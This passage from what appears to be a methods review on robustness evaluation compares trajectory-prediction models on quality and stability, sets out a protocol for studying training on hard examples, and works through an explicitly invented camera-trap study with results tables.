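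ρ = error of the reference / error of the model,

on familiar and on held-out scenarios, took the geometric mean of the two ratios, and averaged over five measures. For *quality*, the reference is a naive model that knows nothing about the road or other vehicles. For *stability*, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split. The table averages their scores over the three shifts.

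| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model performs worst, and it is the most stable only because it had little accuracy to lose. Reporting stability alone would therefore make it look like the best choice.

Stability also depends on how hard the held-out scenarios are. The unusual road layouts were mostly straight roads, and the naive model's best prediction of a vehicle's final position was off by 7.7 metres on them, compared with 10.7 metres on the random split. The easier scenarios raised the model's stability without making it more robust. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

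### A protocol and an example

The following protocol combines these recommendations for a study of training on hard examples.

1. Before training, write down the intended use, the main test and the number of runs. Dhar and colleagues recommend choosing the split to suit the purpose. Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions in advance, of which only five fully held, a good reason not to rely on expectations formed after the results.
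2. Divide the data by source, then select hard examples separately in each part, using filter models that are not in the comparison. This follows Phang and colleagues.
3. Train one model without extra data, one with the hard examples and one with a random sample of the same size. Le Bras and colleagues used such a size-matched control. Repeat each with at least three seeds, as Xu and colleagues advise.
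4. Test on ordinary data, on held-out hard examples and on a shift that played no part in the selection, preferably at several distances. Larson and Shah recommend several splits, and Chen and colleagues a range of shifts.
5. Train a reference model on the target data and test it on other examples from the target, as in the test-to-test comparison in *WILDS*.
6. Give an interval for every difference, and compare the best result with what chance would produce given the number of alternatives tried. This follows Marchenko and Somov.
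7. Report the filter model, the selection rule, the split settings and the dissimilarity of the parts, following Larson and Shah. Add the mix of difficulties and the accuracy by subject, following Sun and colleagues and Uzunoğlu and colleagues.

An invented study of camera-trap images illustrates possible results. The researchers start with 50,000 training images and add 5,000 more. They call an image hard if three ResNet-50 networks with different seeds all misclassify it, and they evaluate a different kind of network. The ordinary test uses images that the training cameras took on other days, while every other test uses only cameras absent from the training data. A classifier trained to distinguish the training images from those of new cameras has an AUC of 0.80 for cameras in the same region and 0.97 for cameras in another region. All scores are averages over five seeds, and the researchers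 tried no other selection rule. The reference model for each row was trained on 50,000 other images of the same kind as the test images.

| Test images | No extra data | 5,000 random images | 5,000 hard images | Hard minus random (95% interval) | Target-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ID (10,000) | 90.0% | 90.6% | 90.3% | −0.3 (−0.8 to +0.2) | 90.0% |
| Hard, selected by the same rule (1,000) | 52.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | +9.0 (+5.9 to +12.1) | 68.0% |
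| New cameras, same region, OOD (2,000) | 78.0% | 79.5% | 80.5% | +1.0 (−0.5 to +2.5) | 86.0% |
| New cameras, another region, OOD (2,000) | 64.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | −1.0 (−2.9 to +0.9) | 82.0% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 11 points on hard images, but 2 of those points came from having more data. On new cameras in the same region, training on hard images narrowed the gap to the reference from 8 points to 5.5. Training on random images narrowed it to 6.5, and the 1-point difference between the two could be due to chance. In the other region, training on hard images narrowed the gap only from 18 points to 17, and training on random images did at least as well.
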